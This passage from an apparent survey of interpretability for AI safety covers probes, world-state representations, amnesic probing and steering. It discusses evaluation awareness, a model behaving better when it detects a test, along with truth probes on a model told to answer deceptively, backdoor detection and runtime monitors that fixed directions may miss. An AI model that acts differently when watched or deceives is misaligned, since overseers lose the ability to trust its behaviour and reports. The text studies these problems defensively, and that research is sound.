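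The evidence for local rules is therefore good, but it explains how the network computes the board, not whether it has one. Edits that create impossible boards still work, which shows that the later layers can handle unfamiliar positions. But the edits skip the step where earlier layers turn a list of moves into a board, so they don't show how reliable that step is when the moves are unfamiliar. The low error rate after training without C5 openings does test that step, but local rules could produce the same result, since the same small patterns occur in games with other openings. Whether the network relies on local rules matters for safety because a large collection of rules can work in millions of ordinary positions and fail in a rare one where several rules misfire together.

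### Maps and dates in language models

Language models contain information about where places are and when events happened. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama-2 models the names of places, historical figures and artworks, along with news headlines. They then trained linear probes on the activations to predict each place's latitude and longitude, or the date associated with each figure, artwork or headline. The dataset of places around the world had 39,585 entries. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones, and the probes were more accurate on larger models.

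A probe can be accurate even if the model does not contain a map. Suppose the activations encoded only which country a place is in. The probe could learn the coordinates of each country during training and put every French town in the middle of France. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left all the places in one country out of the probe's training data, then tested it on those places. They did the same with states, boroughs and periods of time. For each place or event, they measured error as the share of others whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own predicted position was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5.

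| Dataset (largest Llama-2 model) | Variation the probe explains (R², 1 is perfect) | Error, ordinary test | Error, whole country, region or period left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
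| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The errors for dates hardly grew, while those for world places more than doubled but remained far below chance. The probe tended to place the missing countries in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into human coordinates. They could not rule out that the model instead uses a hierarchy of simpler labels, such as continents and regions, which would produce similar results. The results also don't show whether such a map is coherent enough to rely on.

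Most of this evidence comes from probing, but the study includes a few interventions on single neurons in the smallest Llama-2 model. Fixing one "time neuron" at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. Setting a "space neuron" to zero made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". These results show that some neurons that carry spatial or temporal information affect the output. Gurnee and Tegmark did not test whether moving a city on the internal map changed the model's answers about it, which would have been the equivalent of flipping a disc in Othello.

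The map also differs from the Othello board because it represents fixed locations. Paris is in the same place in every prompt, so the model can recall its location from training. A safety case about a vehicle or an agent usually requires the model to track a changing situation.

### Reading who did what from a text

Language models also have to track facts that a text has just introduced. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, describes a way to read such facts. Given the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the method should return WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

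Separate probes first identify the names and occupations. Since the text contains two of each, the method must then match each name to its occupation. It does this by comparing activations in a "binding subspace", a small set of directions in which the activations for Greg and nurse are similar but those for Greg and physicist are not. The matching pairs are then joined into statements. Feng and colleagues hope to use these statements to detect when a model's answer departs from the text it was given, for instance because of a backdoor. The readout is a form of probing and does not by itself show that the model's answers depend on the statements.

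Their validation used a closed world, with a fixed list of possible relations and values. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that such a method is far from open-ended, because it can return only the kinds of statements its probes were built to detect. If Laura were Greg's employer and nobody had trained a probe for employers, the readout would omit that fact.

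*Legible Failures* (2026) applied probes to similar pairings. Each trial supplied new pairings in the prompt, so the models could not have remembered the answers from training. Across 14 models, when the model answered wrongly, the probe's accuracy was about 20 percentage points above chance, with a 95% interval of 10 to 30 points. The activations therefore sometimes contained information about the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one. This is a problem for arguing that a model will behave well because it represents the world well.

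Other results are less encouraging even about whether probes can read world state. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts about objects in several boxes, with operations that changed the boxes' contents. Probes of Llama-3.1-70B did not find the contents of all the boxes together in the activations for the last word. The model's answers alone would not reveal this, since a model might work out one box's contents from the earlier text only when a question requires it. In that case, a monitor designed to read a complete, up-to-date inventory from one place would fail, because the model never assembles one.

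### State in agents and simulated worlds

Othello-GPT only predicts legal moves, whereas Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that plays to win. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela's network represents good moves several steps ahead, and that in some positions these representations are crucial to its choice of move. Their evidence goes beyond probing, and it concerns a possible future rather than the present board. This matters for safety work because an agent's plans depend on states it expects to reach.

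More recent work examines world models in the engineering sense, which are networks built to simulate an environment. Such a model uses each prediction as input for the next, so an error or a correction can affect later predictions. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied three of these models on two video games and a task in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. After each model had made four predictions on its own, the researchers replaced some of its activations, once, with those it computes from the real scene, then let it continue alone.

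The replacement improved the average accuracy of the next eight predictions in all nine combinations of model and task, though in five the benefit shrank as the simulation went on. In one example from the game CoinRun, it raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the replacement. One model stores the correction mainly in the newest image it generates, another in its recurrent memory (the internal state it passes from step to step), and the third in both.

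This is solid causal evidence that the activations contain state the models use, but the replacement copies everything in the chosen activations together, so it does not identify which part represents the terrain or the angle of the pole. Yao and colleagues also tried ten methods that estimate a correction without access to the real scene's activations, and these did much worse. On one model playing Crafter, a survival game, the full replacement raised accuracy by 15.2 percentage points immediately and by an average of 10.8 over the next eight steps. The best estimated corrections raised it by 0.9 and 0.3 points. Of 90 combinations of method, model and task, 25 helped on the validation data but did harm on new test data. Researchers can therefore show that useful state is present, but they cannot yet write to it reliably.

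Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, used a much simpler world of two moving objects, where they could specify the intended change exactly. Their model summarises the past in 192 numbers. A single edit along four directions in this space changed the represented velocity of an object and redirected the model's next 12 predictions. After one step, only 0.8% to 13.7% of the edit's effect, measured by squared size, still lay along the original four directions. The rest had moved to other directions, which the researchers could predict from the model's dynamics. If natural changes of state behave the same way, a runtime alarm that monitors fixed directions could stop detecting a state that still affects the model's predictions.

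All these experiments used games or simulations, not physical robots. They support the claim that learned state can have lasting causal effects, but not yet the claim that engineers could audit that state in a machine working among people.

### From known rules to open environments

In Othello, a short program can turn any list of moves into the correct board, so Nanda and colleagues could train their probe on 3.5 million games with no wrong labels. They also had a complete list of what to look for, 64 squares with three possible states each. The moves fully determine the board, so the network's input contains all the information needed to work it out. After an edit to the network's internal representation of the board, the rules of the game specify exactly which predictions should change.

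Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, make the same point about a simulated grid on which a language model learns to navigate. They can draw strong conclusions from their probes because they have an exact model of the causes behind the training text. Such knowledge can be hard to obtain even in a video game. Yao and colleagues excluded the Atari game Breakout because their detector did not always locate the ball whose position they wanted to score.

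A warehouse falls between Othello and an open environment in how fully researchers can label its state. Its owner can fit floor sensors that give trustworthy labels for one property, a person's position, even when a shelf hides the person from the vehicle's camera. Researchers can then edit the model's representation of that position and check whether the vehicle brakes. They still cannot list everything else that might matter, such as a spilled liquid, a loose cable or a worker about to step backwards, and they will have no probe for anything they leave out.

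For a general agent that reads email and writes code, even the basic labels are in doubt. Its situation includes what its users want, which messages are honest and what its actions will cause next week. People can disagree about these things or find out only afterwards. Researchers can build test cases in which they decide the answers, as Feng and colleagues did with Greg and Laura, and a probe may be very accurate on those cases. Its accuracy on real cases would still be unknown, because researchers have no record of the true state, such as a game board, to check it against.

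## What does an accurate probe establish?

The first premise of the warehouse argument is that a person's position is decodable from the network's activations, and the evidence for it is the accuracy of a probe. A linear probe takes the activations at one point in the network, a list of numbers *h*, and computes a probability for each possible state of the world:

*p* = softmax(*Ah* + *b*).

The matrix *A* contains a row of weights for each state, so *Ah* + *b* is a list of scores, one per state. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Researchers fit *A* and *b* to labelled examples and leave the network itself unchanged. A stronger probe adds a layer of its own,

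*p* = softmax(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁*h*)),

where *g* replaces negative numbers with zero.

### How a probe can be accurate for the wrong reason

If the aisle is empty in 95% of the recordings, a probe that always outputs "empty" is 95% accurate but never detects a person. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on empty aisles with the accuracy on occupied ones, is 50% for this probe, the same as guessing. AUROC would also reveal this failure.

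Leakage between training and test data is harder to spot. Two video frames a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so if one is in the training data and the other in the test data, the probe can succeed just by matching them. Researchers avoid this by keeping whole recordings, or whole aisles, on one side of the split. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) did this with whole families of puzzles, each containing 16 variants of one original. Some of the study's probes were right 80% to 93% of the time on families from the training data but only 24% to 31% on new families. A random split of the variants would probably have hidden much of that gap.

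A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself. A list of Othello moves determines the board, so a large enough probe could in principle learn the rules for flipping discs and compute the board from activations that recorded only the moves. Its accuracy would then not show that the network had learned the rules.

Finally, the label may correlate with a simpler feature. If staff filmed the occupied aisles in the afternoon and the empty ones in the morning, a probe could score well by detecting the difference in light. In text, the length, wording or layout of a prompt can cause the same problem.

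### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do on its own. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word occurred. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

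In an invented warehouse example, researchers film 40 aisles many times each, and half of all the recordings show a person in the vehicle's path. For the control task, they toss a coin once per aisle and label every recording from that aisle "person" or "no person", regardless of whether anyone is there. A linear probe scores 93% on the real task and 58% on the control task, a selectivity of 35 points. A two-layer probe scores 95% and 91%, a selectivity of 4 points. The two-layer probe is slightly more accurate, but it can evidently recognise an aisle and memorise its label, so it may have done the real task by learning which aisles people usually stand in. The linear probe had much less capacity to do this, so its 93% is better evidence about the network. Testing both probes on aisles missing from their training data would show whether they had relied on memorised aisles.

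Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while their two-layer probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two-layer probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was 21.5 points lower. Shrinking its middle layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and barely changed its accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not consistently improve selectivity.

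Hewitt and Liang also found that a comparison with an untrained network can mislead on its own. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a version whose context-processing layers had random weights, which would suggest that training contributed almost nothing. But selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained version. They inferred that the probe relied more on word identity in the untrained version, and more on something the network had learned in the trained one.

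A control task is useful only if its random labels match the shortcut that researchers suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore gave all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat the second control's AUROC by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another, so they used information beyond position.

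For a continuous quantity such as distance, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a ratio instead of a difference: 1 − (probe's error / error with shuffled labels). A probe that locates people with an average error of 0.4 metres, compared with 2 metres with shuffled labels, would score 0.8.

Some researchers dispute selectivity as a way to choose probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table. Choosing the most selective probe therefore means choosing one that is bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked unselective because it scored 74.48% on random labels, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions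 the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Low selectivity is best treated as a warning that a shortcut was available, not as proof that the probe took it.

### A probe that followed the format

Researchers have used probes to test for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model that notices it is being tested might behave better than it would in deployment. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with random probes and with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens. These baselines might not reveal that a probe was reacting to the layout of an exam question.

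Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested for that in Llama-3.1-8B. The standard probe learned to separate benchmark questions from messages users sent to a chatbot, with the two sets matched for length. Devbunova then tested it on users' messages that another model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and on the opening lines of a dialogue benchmark, which look like ordinary conversation. The table gives the share of prompts the probe labelled as evaluation. Ideally this would be 100% in the first two columns of figures and 0% in the last two.

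| Training data for the probe | Benchmark questions | Dialogue benchmark | Users' messages | Users' messages in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and users' messages | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four collections | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe looked nearly perfect on data like its training data, but it was detecting the format. Rewriting users' messages in a formal academic tone, without the exam layout, had almost no effect. Some rewritten prompts accidentally contained a filled-in answer, which hid part of the problem at first. The probe labelled only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice versions as evaluation until Devbunova removed these answers.

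Devbunova concludes from the second row that a probe can learn the real distinction once format no longer predicts the label. That goes a little too far, because the test prompts came from the same four collections as the training prompts, so the probe may have learned to recognise the collections. A harder test would leave one format out of training. The study also covers only one model and only linear probes, and it doesn't show that models lack evaluation awareness. It does show that a probe can reach 98.8% accuracy and still provide almost no evidence of the property it is named for.

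A later study, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair shared a task, style, length and topic, and differed only in whether the wording suggested a test or real use. The study then applied the probe to four separate datasets. Matched pairs remove the layout problem, but a probe built this way might still respond to words such as "benchmark" rather than to subtler signs of a test.

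### Activations contain nothing that the input lacks

A network that uses no randomness computes its activations from its input by a fixed rule. Information theory puts a limit on what such a rule can do. The mutual information *I*(*T*; *R*) is the amount by which knowing the activations *R* reduces uncertainty about a state *T*, measured in bits. If *X* is the input, then

*I*(*T*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *X*).

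*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) states that processing data can lose information but never add any. If a shelf hides a worker from the camera, no layer of the network can reveal her position more accurately than the best possible guess from what the camera does see.

In the information-theoretic sense, the prompt "Paris" determines the city's latitude, because anyone with an atlas could find it from the name. The prompt does not state the latitude, so a language model's weights supply the geography.

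Language models also preserve almost all the information in their input. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that under standard training a transformer language model gives different prompts different activations at the last word, with probability 1. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on each of several models and found no pair with the same activations. They also reconstructed 100 prompts from a small model's activations without error. So the activations contain the whole prompt and everything anyone could work out from it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the difficulty is recovering the text efficiently.

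"The information is in the activations" is therefore a nearly trivial claim about anything the prompt determines. A probe measures how accessible the information is, meaning how well a given type of probe can extract it after a given amount of training. Accessibility is still useful to know. A camera image of an aisle determines where a person is, but no weighted sum of its pixels will reliably give her position. If a weighted sum of the activations does, the network has already done most of the computation needed to locate her.

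### Measuring information in bits

Pimentel and colleagues turned probing into an estimate of mutual information. Let *H*(*T*) be the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activations, and let *H*_q(*T* | *R*) be the probe's average surprise at the correct label, −log₂ of the probability it assigned. Then

*I*(*T*; *R*) ≥ *H*(*T*) − *H*_q(*T* | *R*).

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" compared probes on the language model BERT with probes on fastText vectors, which represent a word by the same numbers in every sentence. In the English data, a word's part of speech carried 3.61 bits of uncertainty. A probe on BERT reduced this to 0.23 bits, so the activations contained at least 3.38 bits about it. A probe on fastText reduced it to 0.39 bits, so BERT's gain over this simple baseline was only 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. The estimated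 gain was positive in just five of the eleven languages tested. For grammatical relations between words, where context matters more, it was positive in all eleven but never more than about 12%.

The true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's activations also identify the word. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) gives the formula for the error in the estimated gain, which is large when the probe fits one set of inputs much better than the other. The negative estimates therefore indicate imperfect probes and limited data.

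Pimentel and colleagues rightly recommend using the most accurate probe available to estimate how much information is present, since it gives the tightest bound. For a safety case, however, such a probe shows only that the information is present, which is nearly always true. Pimentel and colleagues also say that a perfect probe would reveal facts about the language and none about the network, and they urge researchers to find a rigorous measure of how easy the information is to extract.

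One candidate measure is description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, counting the bits that describe the probe itself. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, recounts a result from Voita and Titov, who introduced the measure to probing in 2020. At one layer, a probe scored similarly on real labels (97.5%) and control labels (91.9%), but the real labels took 85 kilobits to transmit and the control labels took 470.

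### Baselines that reconstruct the answer

Since the input already determines so much, a probe's accuracy means little until researchers know what a simpler method could reconstruct. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, made this comparison for the map that Gurnee and Tegmark found in Llama-2. Barenholtz replaced the model's activations with the average of fixed vectors for the words in each place name. These vectors record which words tend to appear together, and no network processes the name. A probe on these vectors explained 50% to 59% of the variation in latitude and longitude, compared with about 88% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia entries explained 79%, but this baseline had an advantage because someone had already identified which place each name referred to.

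Much of the 88% comes from placing towns in the right country. Predicting the average coordinates of each town's country explains 96% to 97% of the variation. Within countries, the correlation between true and predicted latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for one set of word vectors. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method did worse than predicting the average position of the missing places. Llama-2 is still more accurate, with a typical error of 758 kilometres against 2,448 for the Wikipedia vectors. The location of a place is therefore easier to recover from the model than from simple word statistics, but by much less than the probe's score alone suggests.

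Sion's puzzles show how reconstruction can mislead even a careful experimenter. The language model Gemma-4-31B read a description of two branching paths and chose one. The probe succeeded on a pair of related puzzles if, in both, it correctly identified a state on the path that the model was about to reject. The original probe succeeded on 2.0% of pairs, while a baseline that used only the model's choice and a few features of the text succeeded on 19.5%.

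A redesigned probe scored 68.8% on development data, but this does not establish that the model represents the path it rejected. Each puzzle had only two states at the relevant depth, one on each path. A method that found the state on the chosen path and then named the other one scored 81.8%, so the probe could have succeeded without any information specific to the rejected path.

Sion then built pairs of puzzles in which the continuation of the rejected path changed, while the model's choice, the candidate answers and the activations for those candidates stayed identical. Any method that relied only on what stayed the same would give the same answer to both puzzles in a pair, so it could be right at most half the time. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

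### What a failed probe shows

Sion does not conclude that Gemma fails to represent the rejected path, even though the probe's accuracy on it was at chance. In the first run of the final experiment, the probe also failed a positive control, a test on information it should have been able to read. It identified a state on the chosen path only 39.9% of the time, against a required 80%, so Sion treated the whole run as inconclusive. With more data and a better choice of layer, the probe passed this control with 88.6%, but its accuracy on the rejected path was still at chance. This second failure is more informative because the probe could by then read comparable information. When the text gave the changed rules earlier, accuracy on the rejected path rose to 70.3%. The activations for the candidates could then differ as well, so the two conditions aren't strictly comparable, but the probe could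 read the same kind of information in one arrangement and not in the other.

A probe may fail because it was applied in the wrong place. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the next move of language models navigating a grid. To choose promising words in each model's reasoning, they used a method that estimates which words an activation disposes the model to produce. For one model, a linear probe reached a balanced accuracy of 80.0% at these words and 60.9% at random ones. For another, the figures were 50.3% and 32.0%, where guessing gives 25%. Someone who had probed only random words from the second model could easily have reported barely any signal.

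A probe may also fail because it was trained to read the wrong code, as the first linear probes of Othello-GPT did when they tried to read black and white instead of "mine" and "yours". A probe's failure doesn't show that the information is missing, because Pimentel and colleagues' formula sets only a minimum for the information in the activations, and a bad probe produces a low minimum. Nikolaou and colleagues go further and argue that when a probe of a language model fails to recover something about the prompt, missing information is not the reason.

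In a safety case, a failed probe cannot support the claim that a model lacks some representation, such as one of being under test. With good positive controls, it supports the narrower claim that a probe of this type, trained on this much data at these layers and words, did not find a signal that it would have found if the signal were as easy to read as the control. The only firm way to establish absence is to show that the model's input does not contain the information. For example, a vehicle with a camera and no microphone cannot represent a shouted warning, except as far as people's visible reactions reveal it.

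### The claim that a good probe supports

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, accepts probes as evidence that information is present and as a source of hypotheses. It rejects using probe results alone to judge whether a model is safe. It recommends control tasks, the simplest probe that works, and repeated runs with different random seeds and data splits.

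In the warehouse example, the manufacturer could then make a claim like this: "At layer 12, a linear probe locates a person to within 30 centimetres in 96% of recordings from aisles and shifts that were not in its training data. The result is stable across repeated runs. The same probe does far worse on the raw camera image, on an untrained copy of the network and on control labels."

The first sentence may be enough to show that a runtime alarm reads the person's position correctly. The manufacturer needs the comparisons to claim that the network itself has learned to make that position accessible. Even the full claim doesn't establish whether the vehicle brakes because of that position. Interventions such as amnesic probing, which removes the decoded information, can test this.

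## How can one tell whether a model uses the world state it represents?

The second premise of the warehouse argument is that the vehicle stops because its network represents a person ahead. Researchers can test this by removing or changing the person's represented position and checking whether the vehicle behaves differently. Such interventions can mislead, since a large enough change to the activations may make the vehicle brake regardless of what it normally relies on.

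### Why networks keep information they do not use

Training adjusts a network to reduce the errors in its output. Information that never affects the output causes no errors, so training may leave it in place.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a probe can read information that a model doesn't need for its task. Their models read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers trained some models only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help these models decide. A probe could still read tense from one such model's activations with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on the same number of mixed-tense pairs and 50% for guessing.

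Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors, which an earlier training task had produced. With random initial vectors, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, so the probe still did about equally well whether or not tense was useful. In a simpler experiment, a model had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, which did not affect the answer, and a probe could still detect it well above chance. It was harder to detect in smaller models, which suggests that a network with spare capacity is more likely to keep irrelevant information.

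A network may also use one copy of some information and ignore others. In a sentence such as "The keys on the table are old", a probe can tell from the activations for any word whether the subject is singular or plural. In *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček found through interventions that BERT uses only the copies at the subject and at the words that agree with it. The probing metrics of the time could not identify which copies BERT used.

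Even information that a model uses may have a different role from the one its label suggests. Some researchers train probes to read a language model's final answer while it is still reasoning, and take success as a sign that the model has already decided. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested a probe just before a model mentioned a candidate that it would later reject. The probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, against a baseline of 23.4%, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, against a baseline of 18.6%. A probe that reads an answer just before the model writes it may therefore be detecting the next word rather than a decision. The pattern is not general, since the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate with another model, task and type of probe. Han and colleagues also tried interventions, but these failed the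 study's own validity checks.

### Amnesic probing

A more direct test of use is to remove the information and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if a model uses a property for a task, it should do worse without it. In the simplest case, a linear probe reads a yes-or-no property along a direction *w*. Researchers subtract the part of the activations *h* that lies along *w*:

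*h*′ = *h* − ((*w* · *h*) / (*w* · *w*)) *w*.

A probe that uses *w* now gives every input the same score. Other directions may encode the same property, so the researchers train a new probe on the altered activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe predicts the property better than always guessing the most common label. They then run the rest of the model on the resulting activations.

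Any damage to the activations could make a model worse, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. In one, they removed the same number of random directions. In the other, they gave the model the correct labels for the removed property, retrained the layers that followed, and checked whether performance recovered.

They applied the method to BERT, which predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal.

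| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words predicted after removal | Words predicted after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
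| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could identify fairly accurately where phrases started and ended, but removing this information did not harm the model's performance. Grammatical relations were the hardest property to probe, and removing them harmed performance the most. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance to the model.

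In this experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict. With the word hidden, as in BERT's original training, accuracy before removal was 57.7%. Removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. These effects are small, but they suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries when the word is hidden and not when it is visible.

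The size of the damage in the table is less trustworthy. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for grammatical relations and the two part-of-speech properties. The original procedure needed 779 projections to remove grammatical relations, although BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions. Word prediction accuracy fell to 8.7%, but it fell further, to 4.7%, when they removed the same number of random directions. Detailed parts of speech also failed this control, and only coarse ones passed.

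Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried two gentler methods. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average activation for all other labels to the average for that label. LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe could use. All three properties passed the random control with both methods. Removing grammatical relations by mean projection lowered word prediction from 94.1% to 79.5%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 94.0%. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but the loss is about 15 percentage points, not the 87 in the original result. An assessor who required a minimum effect size could have accepted that original result even though most of the damage had nothing to do with grammar.

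If the removal has no effect, the result is harder to interpret. These methods remove only what a linear probe can read. Erasing "black" and "white" from Othello-GPT this way would barely change its predictions, because the network stores "mine" and "yours" instead. A model may also have finished using the information before the layer where the researchers remove it, which is how Elazar and colleagues tentatively explain their result for phrase boundaries. Or a normally inactive part of the model may take over after the removal. A developer who claims that a model can recognise a test but does not act on it would have to rule out all three explanations.

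### Readable but not causal, and causal but barely readable

Even when a probe's direction affects a model's behaviour, the probe may give most weight to features that have little effect on that behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and studied an existing probe for truth. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into 16,384 features, and ranked these by how much weight the probe gave them. They also ranked the features by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

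Tiwari and colleagues then ablated different sets of features. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. An equally large set that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and a random set changed 1%. The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout, so the ablations had not simply broken it.

The researchers chose the shared features partly for their estimated effect on the output, which gave those features an advantage. When they chose features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for the shared features against 8.5% for the probe-only features, with 1.0% for random features. The probe-only features therefore had some effect, but the probe's weights were a poor guide to what drove the answers. Removing the shared features did not make the model more truthful. Among 800 statements,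 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The features seem to have pushed the model towards the word "True", whether or not the statement was true.

A vision model shows more clearly that a probe's accuracy does not establish whether the model uses the information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer network to count black shapes in an image. The network processes the image as a grid of patches and produces its answer from an extra set of activations, the summary token. In the middle layers, a probe read the total count poorly from a patch containing a shape. Yet copying that patch's activations from an image with two shapes into a run on an image with one changed the network's answer from one to two. In the final layers, a probe read the count from the same kind of patch with over 90% accuracy, but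 copying the activations no longer changed the answer.

A probe could read the count from the summary token with about 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but patching the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers are still adding information from the image patches to the summary token, which would dilute or replace the copied information. If so, the network may well use the count stored there, and the intervention failed only because the image patches restored the original count. The experiments used one trained network and very simple images, with 20 pairs for patching, so they show that probing and patching results can disagree but not how often they do.

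Researchers can sometimes read a quantity accurately from a model but cannot control the behaviour they associate with it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that moves through a small grid, picks up a key and unlocks a door. Before the model began to reason, probes detected with 100% accuracy whether it held the key and whether the door was open. In three examples, the model chose to walk into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly stated that the wall blocked its way.

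A probe could also read how settled the model's choice of action was from the last few words of its reasoning, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual values. Okcu and colleagues tried to steer the model at this point by adding a direction associated with a particular action to its activations. The model chose that action in 3.6% of cases, exactly as often as when they added a random direction of the same size. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) with those from another run redirected 20.8% of choices. Adding a sentence to the text saying that the model's second choice was correct was far more effective. The model then switched in every case where it had been less than 70% sure, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% sure.

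The experiment by Okcu and colleagues shows that high readability at some point in a model does not guarantee control there. They rightly do not conclude that the model had a highly readable state it did not use, because the probe and the steering differed in two ways. The probe measured how settled the choice was, whereas the steering was meant to change which action the model chose. The probe could also combine the activations in a nonlinear way, while the steering followed a single direction. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the model uses its information about the key, the door or the walls.

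Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, compared reading and steering the same property more closely. Their prompts described gamblers and investors whose gains or losses were either settled or still open, a difference that affects how much risk people take. From 756 pairs of prompts, they computed a direction in Gemma 3 4B's activations that also separated the two situations on new prompts. Steering along this direction had no clear effect on the model's wagers. The median change was zero at every strength, and steering either way along it slightly raised the average wager.

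Walsh and Barkett also asked the model to label each situation as settled or open. Steering towards "settled" with a closely related direction raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12.0%. If the intervention hardly changes the answers to a direct question about the property, it may be too weak to reveal whether the property influences wagers. A failed intervention is much more informative when the same method, at the same place and strength, has already changed something it should change.

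### Steering far outside the normal range

An intervention can succeed because it is much larger than any change that occurs naturally. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) examines a popular steering method that uses "function vectors". To build one for English-to-Spanish translation, researchers average selected activations over many prompts that contain example word translations. Adding the vector to a prompt with scrambled examples can make the model translate correctly.

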